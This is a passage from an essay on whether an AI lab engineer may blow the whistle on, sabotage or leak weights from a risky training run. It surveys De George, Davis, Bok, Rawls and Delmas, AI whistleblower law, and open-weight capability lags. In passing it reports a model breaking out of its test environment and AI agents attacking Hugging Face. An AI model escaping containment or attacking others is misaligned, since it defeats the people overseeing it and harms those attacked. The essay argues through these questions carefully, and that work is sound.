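| Can anyone hold her to account? | Yes, unless she reports anonymously | Only if she comes forward or someone identifies her | Hardly: she looks like a struggling employee | Only if she confesses or someone identifies her |

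Some of these answers depend on how the employee acts. She can make herself accountable by signing a leak or by confessing to sabotage within the hour. She can also leak a document that exposes a danger but contains nothing a rival could use. But even if she confesses to sabotage, she has already made a decision that belonged to her managers.

The five points don't produce a strict ranking. A careless leak of security details could do far more harm than deleting a file that colleagues can quickly restore. Still, reporting does best on nearly every point, and someone who chooses another option needs a reason why a report wouldn't be enough.

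### Three theories of whistleblowing

The philosopher Richard De George developed a widely used set of conditions from the case of the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In *Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (1981), he argued that engineers may go public if the product will do serious and considerable harm, they have told their superiors, and they have tried every channel inside the company, up to the board. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm. De George didn't want to demand that engineers be moral heroes, which helps explain why his conditions for a duty are so strict.

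The engineer has told her managers but not the board, so she would have to go to the board first. The condition about harm is harder to apply, because she thinks only that the run might cause a disaster. If De George's "will" means near-certainty, she fails the test, and so would almost anyone who warns of a rare catastrophe. If any small chance is enough, workers at every chemical plant could go public. Her documents would convince an impartial observer that the previous model broke out of its test environment, but probably not that the next run will end in catastrophe. She also has little reason to think a newspaper story would stop the run. On De George's account, she may be permitted to speak but probably has no duty to.

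Michael Davis thought this approach misdescribed many real whistleblowers. His main example in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly testified about the launch decision after the shuttle had exploded and its crew had died, so his testimony could not prevent that harm. Davis proposed that whistleblowers should speak mainly to avoid complicity in a wrong. His theory applies to a person who learns something through her work for a legitimate organisation that she joined voluntarily. She must reveal it if she believes that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. These beliefs must be justified and true.

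The engineer meets most of these conditions, since she learned of the danger at work and is helping to prepare the run. The run's being lawful doesn't matter, because Davis is concerned with moral wrongdoing. If it is seriously wrong to gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it, she may have a duty to speak even if nobody will listen, a conclusion De George would reject. But if her managers are right that a pause would hand the lead to a more reckless company, the run may not be wrong, and then she has no such duty.

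Davis's theory gives a lab employee little protection from the unilateralist's curse. She can't check whether her belief is true separately from whether it is justified, and the most alarmed of her two hundred colleagues will be the most ready to conclude that such a belief is true. De George's impartial observer is a better safeguard because the employee has to ask what someone without her fears would conclude from the documents.

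Sissela Bok, in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980), identified three elements of whistleblowing: dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation. As a dissenter, the whistleblower has to get the facts right and consider how serious and imminent the danger is. Because she breaches her loyalty to colleagues, she should try internal channels first, unless there is no time or they are clearly useless. Because she accuses particular people, she owes them fairness. She should examine her motives and, where possible, speak under her own name so that they can answer her.

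Bok also thought that a whistleblower's alarm must concern a present or imminent danger. Safety defects in a transit system already carrying passengers would qualify, but possible problems in a system far from completion would not. The engineer's case falls between these, since the run starts in three weeks but the dangerous model doesn't exist yet.

Bok's point about accusation suggests a way to handle this uncertainty. The engineer's managers may have hidden nothing and judged the same results differently. She can report what the tests found and why she thinks the safeguards are too weak without accusing anyone of bad faith. That would be fairer to her managers and might make it easier for them to change their minds.

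All three theories justify disclosure because other people need the information to respond. Someone who secretly damages a training run tells nobody anything, so the theories don't justify her sabotage even if she meets all their conditions.

### When the complaint is about risk

These theories work best when an employee can point to something her employer has done wrong. If a company has falsified a test, investigators can compare the record with the result. But the engineer's complaint is a forecast, and her managers may agree with all her facts and still find the risk acceptable. Even the outcome may not settle who was right. If the run carries a 10% chance of disaster, no disaster will happen nine times out of ten, and she will look like an alarmist even though her estimate was correct.

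Most whistleblower law has the same limitation. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, found that US federal law protects people who report safety problems in aviation, mining and nuclear power but has no such rules for AI companies. AI staff who want to report a danger that breaks no law sometimes have to present it as an offence. In a securities complaint filed in July 2024, OpenAI employees alleged that the company had misled investors by failing to meet its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that, by this logic, employees of a company that made no commitments would have no protection, however dangerous its models were.

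One solution is to protect warnings about danger as well as reports of illegality. For decades, US federal law has protected government employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) proposes the same standard for AI companies. Its example is a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its tests, as one did before the attack on Hugging Face, and warned the government. It is unclear whether current law would protect that employee.

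Specific safety commitments allow employees to report a broken promise instead of a predicted danger. If a lab has promised to carry out certain checks before training a more capable model, an employee can report that it skipped them without having to prove that the model is dangerous. An outsider can also verify such a report much more easily than a forecast.

### What the law protects

As of December 2026, none of the main whistleblower laws or bills on AI protects sabotage, and only the European Union's rules protect some disclosures to the press.

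| | Status | Covers a lawful but dangerous run? | Covers a leak to the press? | Covers sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, for some safety staff and extreme risks | No | No |
| EU whistleblower rules | Cover the AI Act since August 2026 | No: the report must concern a breach of law | Sometimes | No |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | No | No |

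California's law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, bars developers of the largest models from punishing a covered employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model evading its developer's control, which is close to what the engineer fears.

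But she may not be a covered employee. The law reserves that status for people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and her job is to prepare training runs. Other employees can still rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of violations. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so if the run violates her lab's framework, she can report that under the older law.

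The law may protect an employee who reports a leak of model weights, but not one who leaks them. It counts unauthorised removal or alteration of weights that leads to death or injury as a critical safety incident, which the lab must report to the state. A separate bill in the US Senate would make the Pentagon's large AI suppliers report theft and sabotage of their models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

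In the EU, the Whistleblowing Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Koivula and Koch, whose guide predates the change, explain that the directive protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach, even if an investigation later finds none. They can report inside the company or to an authority, in either order. They may go to the press if an earlier report gets no proper response, usually within three months. They may go straight to the press if they reasonably believe the public interest is in imminent danger, such as from irreversible damage, or if they have good reason to fear retaliation or collusion by the authorities.

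These exceptions might not help the engineer. Her working relationship would have to fall under EU law, and she would have to identify a suspected breach. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. National versions of the directive also differ.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do more for her. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to speed the Act through the Senate in late September and that it was still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were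 still negotiating the defence bill's contents at the start of December. If neither measure passes before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to start again.

The bill would protect disclosures to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to newspapers. Existing trade secret law is similar. Wilson and colleagues note that a whistleblower can legally give trade secrets to a lawyer or government official in confidence, but not to the media. The law therefore treats the recipient as morally important, as the five-point comparison does. Advocates wrote several of these accounts, and Koch, who runs a support organisation for AI whistleblowers, co-wrote three. Their readings of the statutes are useful, but they have a reason to stress gaps in legal protection.

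### Why a report partly escapes the curse

If all two hundred people with access are willing to sabotage a run they judge harmful, at least one of them will almost certainly do so, whether stopping the run would be harmful (a value of −1) or beneficial (+1).

If employees report a run instead of stopping it themselves, at least one of them will almost certainly send a report. But the most alarmed employee then decides only whether an official examines the evidence, and the official judges separately whether to stop the run. If the official's errors were independent of the employees' and just as large, the official would stop 16% of the runs that should continue and 84% of those that shouldn't. If access to the lab's records and experts halved the size of the official's errors, the figures would be 2% and 98%.

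A report is still partly subject to the curse. An inquiry takes up staff time even when it finds nothing, and the official may share the engineer's mistake if he sees only the documents she picked. His review is also a weaker filter when she can try several recipients, as a leaker can with newspapers. Five agencies that could each halt the run would create the same problem, so it helps if one agency has the final say.

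The calculation also assumes that the official has the power to stop the run and can decide in time. Someone who defends sabotage will deny at least one of these assumptions.

### The case for sabotage

The engineer's run starts in three weeks. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has a reporting tool for whistleblowers. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office tells whistleblowers within fourteen working days whether it has the authority to handle their case, and within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done about it. The engineer might not learn that she had written to the right office until a few days before the run.

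The officials may also lack the power to act. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, require companies to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But a lawful training run in California may be outside its jurisdiction. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a run. In November 2026 a group of American business leaders was still calling for the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

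Suppose the engineer has gone to the board and every authority she can find, and one of them is taking her evidence seriously but needs two months. She damages the preparations, which hurts nobody but delays the lab by two months, then immediately confesses and hands over her evidence. She could claim that she has only postponed the decision until someone with authority can make it, rather than taking it away from others. She may have prevented a disaster that no later report could undo, and if she is wrong, the lab has lost money and time.

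This is a serious argument, but one of its two complaints about disclosure supports it better than the other. A delay helps if officials are merely slow, because it gives them time to act. But if no authority can ever act, the lab will repeat the run after two months, and the engineer will have gained nothing unless something else has changed. She would then have to keep sabotaging runs, and could no longer claim she was only postponing the decision.

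Three weeks also gives the engineer time to act openly. An official may need months to finish an inquiry, but he can call the lab and ask for a short pause on the day he receives her report. A board member or a senator can do the same. Sabotage adds something only if all of them have failed to get a pause or refused to ask for one. A refusal should worry the engineer, because it may mean that informed people with no stake in the project found her evidence weak.

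Sabotage could also discredit the engineer's evidence. She wants officials to believe her test results, but once she has admitted damaging the lab's systems, its lawyers can ask whether she also tampered with the tests. An official who was about to take her seriously might have to spend the two months investigating her.

The argument is therefore much stronger when a particular authority is about to act than when everyone in charge seems indifferent. But an employee is more likely to consider sabotage in the second situation, because she will feel that nobody else will help.

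### Should employees stop doing good work?

In 2026 the LessWrong post *OpenAI employees* urged the company's staff to stay in their jobs and stop doing good work. The author was angry that OpenAI had agreed to work with the US military on terms that, in the author's view, allowed autonomous weapons and mass surveillance Anthropic had refused to support. The author argued that cancelling subscriptions would make little difference because most of OpenAI's money came from investors who hoped its systems would replace workers. The author asked less of employees than those who said they had a duty to resign, and added that being fired would do them little harm during an AI boom.

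Many replies were hostile, and the main objection was to the dishonesty. One commenter argued that employees lead whoever hires them, and then their colleagues every day, to expect that they are all on the same side. The commenter also said that every contract includes an unwritten promise not to use it to harm the other party. Someone who breaks that promise whenever he disapproves of the other side becomes very hard to deal with, because everyone has to keep checking whether he has turned against them.

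Defenders of the post answered that an employee agrees to do certain work for pay, not to maximise the company's success. They also said that OpenAI had broken its side of the bargain first, because it began as a charitable project for the benefit of humanity, then became a profit-making company, and was now working for the military. The critic accepted this as a legitimate point, but thought anyone proposing sabotage should set out the employer's misconduct in detail, since a writer could call for underhand tactics against any unpopular company.

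The same critic allowed that corporate sabotage might sometimes be justified, but said that considering an employer unethical was "far too low a bar" and that a society in which everyone sabotaged such employers would barely function. The curse makes this objection stronger. In a firm of two hundred people, if each has only a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the firm deserves sabotage, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. Arms makers, abortion clinics, oil companies and animal laboratories all have employees who may come to think their employer is doing something terrible. An OpenAI employee who claims an exception needs a reason that these people couldn't also give. Extreme stakes might be one, but the post relied mainly on military contracts and Sam Altman's character.

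A third commenter thought the conflict between helping humanity and staying loyal to an employer would be hard to resolve if employees had no honourable way out, but OpenAI's employees could simply resign. This argument is persuasive for most staff, who can find well-paid work elsewhere. It is less persuasive for someone whose knowledge or position could no longer be used to improve safety if she left, although she can hardly use that position well while deliberately doing poor work.

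Another commenter questioned whether a slowdown would help. If OpenAI fell behind, Google DeepMind or xAI might win the race, and an employee who did poor alignment work would make OpenAI's own models more dangerous.

One commenter distinguished work-to-rule protests from sabotage, a distinction the post had blurred. In a work-to-rule protest, employees do only what their contracts require, which they can do without lying. The commenter thought this was probably justified against an evil employer, whereas planting faults in the company's code was not. The unilateralist's curse is also less of a problem for work-to-rule, because one person who stops doing extra work barely affects a large project. The project slows noticeably only if many people independently reach the same judgment, and if that many agree, they can tell their managers openly what they won't do and why.

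## Can lab employees claim civil disobedience or conscientious objection?

Rosa Parks broke the law when she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and so did many pacifists who refused military service. Philosophers call her act civil disobedience and theirs conscientious objection, and most accept that both can be justified. An employee who openly refuses a task at an AI lab has a good claim to be a conscientious objector, and one who publishes evidence under her own name comes close to civil disobedience. An anonymous leaker has a weaker claim to either label, and a secret saboteur has almost none.

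### What the terms mean

The philosopher John Rawls gave the standard definition of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In an extract, *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, he describes it as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or policy. The protester appeals to a sense of justice she shares with the majority and accepts the legal consequences. Rawls thinks this openness is evidence of her sincerity, which is useful because it is hard to convince others, or even to be sure oneself, that one broke the law for reasons of conscience.

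Rawls uses "conscientious refusal" for disobeying a more or less direct order with the authorities' knowledge, such as a soldier's refusal to obey an order he finds plainly immoral. The soldier need not hope to persuade anyone. Rawls calls hidden disobedience "conscientious evasion", as when people secretly broke laws that required them to return escaped slaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, by Candice Delmas and Kimberley Brownlee, defines conscientious objection more broadly, as refusing to follow a rule, mandate or legal directive out of personal opposition to it. An employer's instruction can count as such a rule.

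The table applies these conditions to four things the engineer could do. Any disclosure in it is to the press, since a lawful report to a regulator isn't disobedience.

| | Open refusal of a task | Signed disclosure | Anonymous leak | Covert sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it break the law? | Usually not, though it may breach her contract | Often, if it reveals trade secrets | Often, if it reveals trade secrets | Yes |
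| Is it public? | Partly: her managers know | Yes, once it appears | No: she hides her name | No |
| Is it non-violent? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed: it damages property |
| Is it conscientious? | Yes, if she is sincere | Yes, if she is sincere | Perhaps, but she can't easily show it | Perhaps, but she can't easily show it |
| Does she accept the penalty? | Yes | Yes, if she stays to face it | No | No |
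| Does she appeal to a shared sense of justice? | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, through what she reveals | No |
| Is she refusing to do something herself? | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Result** | **Conscientious objection** | **Close to civil disobedience** | **Fails on publicity and penalty** | **Fails on publicity, penalty and appeal** |

The signed disclosure falls short of Rawls's definition in one respect. He expects fair notice, but an employee who announced that she was about to publish documents would lose access to them. Brownlee's *Expert Report* (2023), written for the trial of two climate activists in Canada, drops advance warning from the definition because giving it tends to defeat the protest. It also drops non-violence and loyalty to the legal system. In Brownlee's version, a civil disobedient conscientiously breaks a legal norm in order to communicate, and seeks change through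 deliberation rather than coercion.

Some philosophers, including Brownlee, also accept that civil disobedience can be secret if the person later takes responsibility. On this view, Edward Snowden committed civil disobedience when he secretly copied documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, because he later came forward and defended the leak. A saboteur who confessed soon afterwards could also meet this condition, but she would still have forced her managers to stop instead of persuading them.

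The saboteur might reply that respected protesters have used coercion too, but she destroys other people's work, and by the time she confesses, nobody can prevent the delay. Martin Luther King thought appeals to conscience were not enough without "some form of constructive coercive power", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts boycotts and land occupations that delay pipelines among coercive tactics. But the 40,000 people who boycotted the buses in Montgomery, Alabama, withheld their own fares, and the police can see and remove a pipeline blockade.

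An employee who secretly works slowly has a somewhat better claim, because she could call it conscientious evasion. That description fits if she only wants to avoid taking part in something she thinks is wrong, but not if she wants to delay the whole project, because then she is trying to control what her colleagues achieve.

### Is the wrong clear enough?

An act can be civil disobedience and still be unjustified. Rawls thinks people should normally reserve civil disobedience for serious and obvious injustices, such as denying a minority the vote, and use it only after ordinary political appeals have failed. He would leave most economic policy to the political process. Judgments about such policy depend on speculative beliefs, statistics and "plain hunch", so it is hard to rule out prejudice or convince others of one's good faith.

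The engineer's complaint resembles the economic cases more than the denial of a vote. She could argue that it is unjust to risk people's lives without their consent, and most people share that principle. But people accept small risks from strangers all the time, such as the risk of being hit by a car, so whether the lab's work is unjust depends on how large the risk is, which she and her managers disagree about.

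Critics think Rawls draws the line too narrowly. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar distinction between justice and policy, and found anti-nuclear protests unjustifiable because they rested on judgments about policy. Robert Goodin replied that the distinction was flimsy. Brownlee requires a just cause, last resort and restraint in the means used, and she thinks some illegal climate protests meet these conditions as well as Parks did. A disclosure about AI could also qualify on her account, but the engineer would have to show that her cause is just while experts still disagree about the danger.

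Rawls adds a condition that resembles a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. If one minority may disobey, so may every other minority with an equally good case, and together they could damage a just constitution. He suggests that they coordinate, and warns that an injured group is tempted to think its claims are as strong as anyone's. His main concern here is too many justified protests, while the curse concerns people who are wrong about their case. Open protest limits the harm such people do because the majority can hear their argument and reject it, which it can't do when they act in secret.

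### A company is not a state

Rawls's theory of civil disobedience concerns a conflict between the duty to obey laws passed by a democratic majority and the duty to oppose injustice. A lab's managers don't act for a democratic majority, so an employee who defies them shows less disrespect for democracy than a citizen who breaks a law. Later philosophers have defended disobedience against banks, insurers, factory farms and private universities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

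However, the engineer chose her employer and agreed to its terms, unlike most citizens, who are born into their state. Rawls thinks people acquire obligations when they join a private association if its aims are legitimate and its arrangements fair. Her obligation to help with the run may therefore lapse if the run is reckless, but whether it is reckless again depends on the disputed risk.

An employee's promise of confidentiality raises a similar problem. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, argues that the moral weight of a promise depends partly on its content. A gangster who promises his boss he'll keep quiet about a murder isn't bound by it. A lab could answer that confidentiality is what Joseph Raz calls an exclusionary duty, which requires a person to set aside her own view of the merits. If employees decided for themselves whether to keep each secret, the promise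 would protect very little.

Delmas replies with an argument from Brownlee's earlier work. The formal rules of a job can't anticipate every situation, so they sometimes conflict with the moral responsibilities that give the job its point. When they do, the responsibilities should normally come first. This argument would strongly support a safety tester whose manager tells her to leave out a failed test, since her job exists to find failures. It offers weaker support for the engineer, whose job is to prepare training runs, not to decide which ones should happen.

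### Refusing, resigning and Joseph Rotblat

Unlike a conscript, who may go to prison for refusing to fight, a lab engineer can resign. If she only wants to avoid taking part in something wrong, resigning fully achieves that. This is a strong objection to sabotage, because she would be using access that the lab gives her only while it trusts her, and she doesn't need that access to avoid taking part. Open refusal is hardly affected by the objection, since it lets the lab reassign or dismiss her.

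The usual argument against resigning is that if everyone who shares the engineer's fears leaves, the people who are least worried will make all the decisions. That is a good reason to stay and argue or refuse particular tasks. It doesn't justify staying to sabotage the work, because a saboteur has to hide her criticism to keep her access.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who helped start Britain's atomic bomb project, later resigned from the American one. He had joined to prevent a Nazi victory. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When it became evident late that year that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, Rotblat asked permission to leave. In *Retrospective*, an appreciation in *Science*, Holdren calls him the only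 scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

The head of intelligence at Los Alamos responded with a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, though his superior, James Chadwick, had allowed the visits. Rotblat could easily disprove the reported conversations, and the intelligence chief admitted the file was worthless. The chief still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, and they agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

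Rotblat's departure did not stop the project, and the United States used two atomic bombs against Japan the following August. Many colleagues who shared his motives stayed, but they put off arguing about the bomb. Some wanted to see whether the theory worked and to leave the debate about using the bomb until after the first test. Others meant to wait until the war ended, because they believed the bomb would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. A critic who stays to preserve her influence can keep putting off using it until the decision has been made.

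Rotblat turned to medical physics and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. He helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss such dangers, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. Nobody can know whether he would have achieved more by staying, but the secrecy order in 1944 kept his colleagues from learning why he, the only person to leave, had done so. OpenAI's old non-disparagement terms could similarly have kept staff from learning why their colleagues left. If a lab tells unhappy employees that they can always resign, it should also let them explain why they did.

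### Delmas's defence of uncivil disobedience

Delmas's *A Duty to Resist* (2018) goes further than Rawls. The standard view assumes a society that is already nearly just, as Crooked Timber's *a superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018) explains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Delmas argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as the Samaritan duty to help people in serious danger, can also require people to resist injustice, sometimes by covert, evasive, offensive or violent means.

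Her view is most persuasive when applied to covert rescue. Someone sheltering a person who had escaped slavery could not tell the authorities without sending him back to his owner. The rescuer was trying to protect him, not to persuade the majority, so it makes little sense to object that she acted in secret. If the engineer is right about the run, everyone alive needs rescuing, and a saboteur could say she is helping them in the only way left to her.

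Someone who hides a fugitive knows whom she is protecting and from whom, and has good reason to think he is safer hidden. An engineer who sabotages a training run, however, has to guess whether the run is dangerous and whether wrecking it would make anyone safer. The encyclopedia lists sabotage as a kind of uncivil disobedience but says each kind needs its own assessment, so a good argument for hiding fugitives doesn't automatically justify sabotage.

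Delmas's 2015 article sets out more definite tests for leaks of classified government information. She calls such leaks political vigilantism, because the leaker crosses the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the state distributes or uses power. In a democracy this is wrong unless something outweighs it, since citizens collectively decide who holds which powers. She thinks a leak can be justified if it meets three constraints.

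- **Subject:** the state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
- **Lawful attempts first:** the leaker has tried lawful ways of making the information public, unless there is reason to think they would be useless.
- **Minimising harm:** she chooses the recipients carefully and edits out details that could endanger people.

Delmas doesn't require the leaker to accept punishment or reveal her name, because the consequences for whistleblowers are so severe. She defends Snowden even though he fled and didn't try to go through his superiors. Four NSA whistleblowers had already tried lawful channels and suffered for it, and the government had charged one of them, Thomas Drake, under the Espionage Act. She is more critical of Chelsea Manning, who gave WikiLeaks diplomatic cables that nobody had properly edited, but thinks the benefits to public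 debate may still have justified that leak.

Delmas treats corporate whistleblowing separately, so applying her constraints to a lab extends her theory. In one way a lab leak is easier to defend than a government leak, since voters never decided what the company may keep secret, although elected legislatures did pass the laws that protect trade secrets. The subject constraint also helps the engineer, because it doesn't require the hidden policy to be illegal. For example, a lab that conceals its model's escape from a test environment is arguably hiding something the public should debate.

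An anonymous leak of those results could therefore meet all three constraints even though it doesn't fit Rawls's definition. The leaker would first have to try the board and a regulator, or have evidence as strong as Drake's prosecution that trying them would be pointless. A general suspicion of managers isn't enough, and the OpenAI dismissals of 2026 are weaker evidence than Drake's case because the company and the researchers disagree about why they happened. The leaker would also have to remove technical details that a rival could use and give the documents to a careful journalist.

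Secret sabotage fails the first constraint because the public learns nothing from it. For the same reason, it doesn't fit the category that *Charting Dissent* proposes for political whistleblowing. The paper treats such whistleblowing as civil dissent against government secrecy, separate from both civil disobedience and conscientious objection.

Delmas may underestimate how often leakers will misjudge what the public needs to know. She says the risk from deluded leakers is "next to null" if they try lawful channels and minimise harm, and that past leaks exposed secrets almost everyone agrees the public should have known. But when two hundred people have access, the person most eager to publish decides what becomes public. Careful editing reduces the damage from a mistaken leak, but doesn't make one less likely.

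### Who speaks for the public?

The engineer might claim that she is defending democracy, since nobody voted to let her employer take such a risk. Rawls would accept part of this, since he holds that each person must decide for herself whether disobedience is justified, guided by shared political principles, and that the final court of appeal is "the electorate as a whole". Brownlee adds that civil disobedience can correct an unfairness in democratic politics, where the people with the most money and the greatest interest in the status quo are usually heard the most. Both arguments support someone who brings evidence to the public, but not someone who secretly stops the run, because she leaves the public out of the decision just as her managers did.

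A saboteur could argue that extinction would end democracy, so stopping a training run keeps the public's choice open. For the same reason, courts sometimes order a pause before deciding a case, but a judge hears both sides first, and the losing side can appeal. An employee at another lab could use the saboteur's argument to justify secretly speeding up a project, if he believed that voters would lose their freedom if an authoritarian rival built superintelligence first.

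Suppose a reliable poll found that 70% of the public wanted AI development to slow down. The engineer could then say she was carrying out the majority's wishes, whereas Rawls's protesters usually speak for a minority. But, as with an imagined vote, people who approve of her aim may not approve of her method, and many of those polled might change their answer if foreign rivals kept going. Voters can also remove politicians who ignore polls, but they have no such power over an anonymous employee.

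Such a poll would still support her case for disclosure, because it would show that people care about the subject and probably want evidence about it. But it would weaken her case for acting in secret, because a public that already leans toward her view is more likely to respond to what she tells it.

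## Would leaking model weights reduce the danger?

Leaking the weights of a leading AI model would probably make a catastrophe more likely, because everyone who obtained a copy would gain the model's abilities and nobody could take the copies back. The engineer fears the model that her lab is about to train, but she could leak only the weights of its predecessor, which broke out of its test environment. The training run would go ahead as planned, and strangers would be running copies of a model she already distrusts.

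### What a leak would do to the usual safety aims

People who worry about AI mostly want to slow the race between labs, keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, gain time for safety research, and let outsiders examine the models.

A leak is unlikely to slow the race between AI labs. Rivals would get for free a model that the lab had spent heavily on computing power to produce, and they could study it or train it further. Labs have kept building bigger models even though free ones have followed the leading ones closely since at least 2023. This is evidence against the argument that investors will stop paying for expensive training if the result may end up free on the internet.

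Leaking the weights would more clearly increase the danger of misuse. A lab that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute studies open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers permanently lose all these options once the weights are out. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. A leak would also increase the danger if the model itself is the threat, because the lab can't monitor or shut down copies on private machines.

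A leak would also take away the lead that lets the lab pause. Suppose the engineer's lab is four months ahead of its nearest rival and needs three months to find out why its model broke out. It can pause for those three months and still be ahead. If the rival has the same weights, any pause puts the lab behind. The engineer may believe, perhaps correctly, that her managers don't intend to pause, but a new board or a regulator might want to use the lead later, and a leak would take that choice away from them too.

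A leak could even strengthen the case for racing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants labs to slow down voluntarily until they have common safety standards, but he writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. A powerful model circulating without safeguards would be a very good example of such a threat.

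### The case for letting everyone study the model

Outside scrutiny is the aim a leak might serve. AISI acknowledges that some kinds of safety research require the weights, because researchers need to examine what happens inside a model as well as what it writes. Researchers with a leaked copy wouldn't need the lab's permission, and the lab couldn't choose what they saw. That independence has some value. Hindustan Times reports that METR, after taking part in a pilot that placed outside researchers at OpenAI, said the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

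Defenders can use freely available models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, thinks this is overstated. In TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a hospital can't change tactics as fast as a ransomware gang, which can do so in a week.

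Hugging Face didn't need a leak, however, because Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 on purpose. A stolen model would be less useful to the people the engineer most wants to help. Lawyers at universities and research institutes may well advise against using it, but legal concerns wouldn't stop criminals.

### How long before others have the same abilities?

The other argument for a leak is that it would make little difference, because open-weight models with similar abilities will appear soon anyway. This is partly true, and researchers have measured how long such models take to appear.

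Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. By this measure, the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the best model of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag grew to six months if the open-weight model had to score higher than the older model. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

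Three other estimates concern cyberattacks, where a leak could do harm quickly.

| What the researchers compared | How far open-weight models lagged |
|---|---|
| General ability, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Individual hacking skills, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 months |
| Attacks on whole simulated networks, mid-2026 (AISI) | Almost 7 months |
| Cyber ability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

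AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get anything as good. A leak uses up some of that time. Suppose defenders need T months to make the repairs, and an open-weight model as capable as the new closed one appears after L months. Without a leak, attackers have such a model for the last T − L months of the repairs, or not at all if L is longer than T. If someone leaks the new model on the day it is finished, they have it for all T months. So

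extra months of exposure = L or T, whichever is smaller

If the repairs take six months and the lag is four months, the leak lengthens the exposure from two months to six. If the lag is seven months, the leak creates six months of exposure where there would have been none. But if the model is already three months old and the lag is four months, a leak adds only one month of exposure. The harm therefore depends heavily on which model is leaked, and leaking last year's model might do very little harm.

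A few months can matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so part of the danger already exists, but a leaked model would be six or seven months ahead of GLM-5.3.

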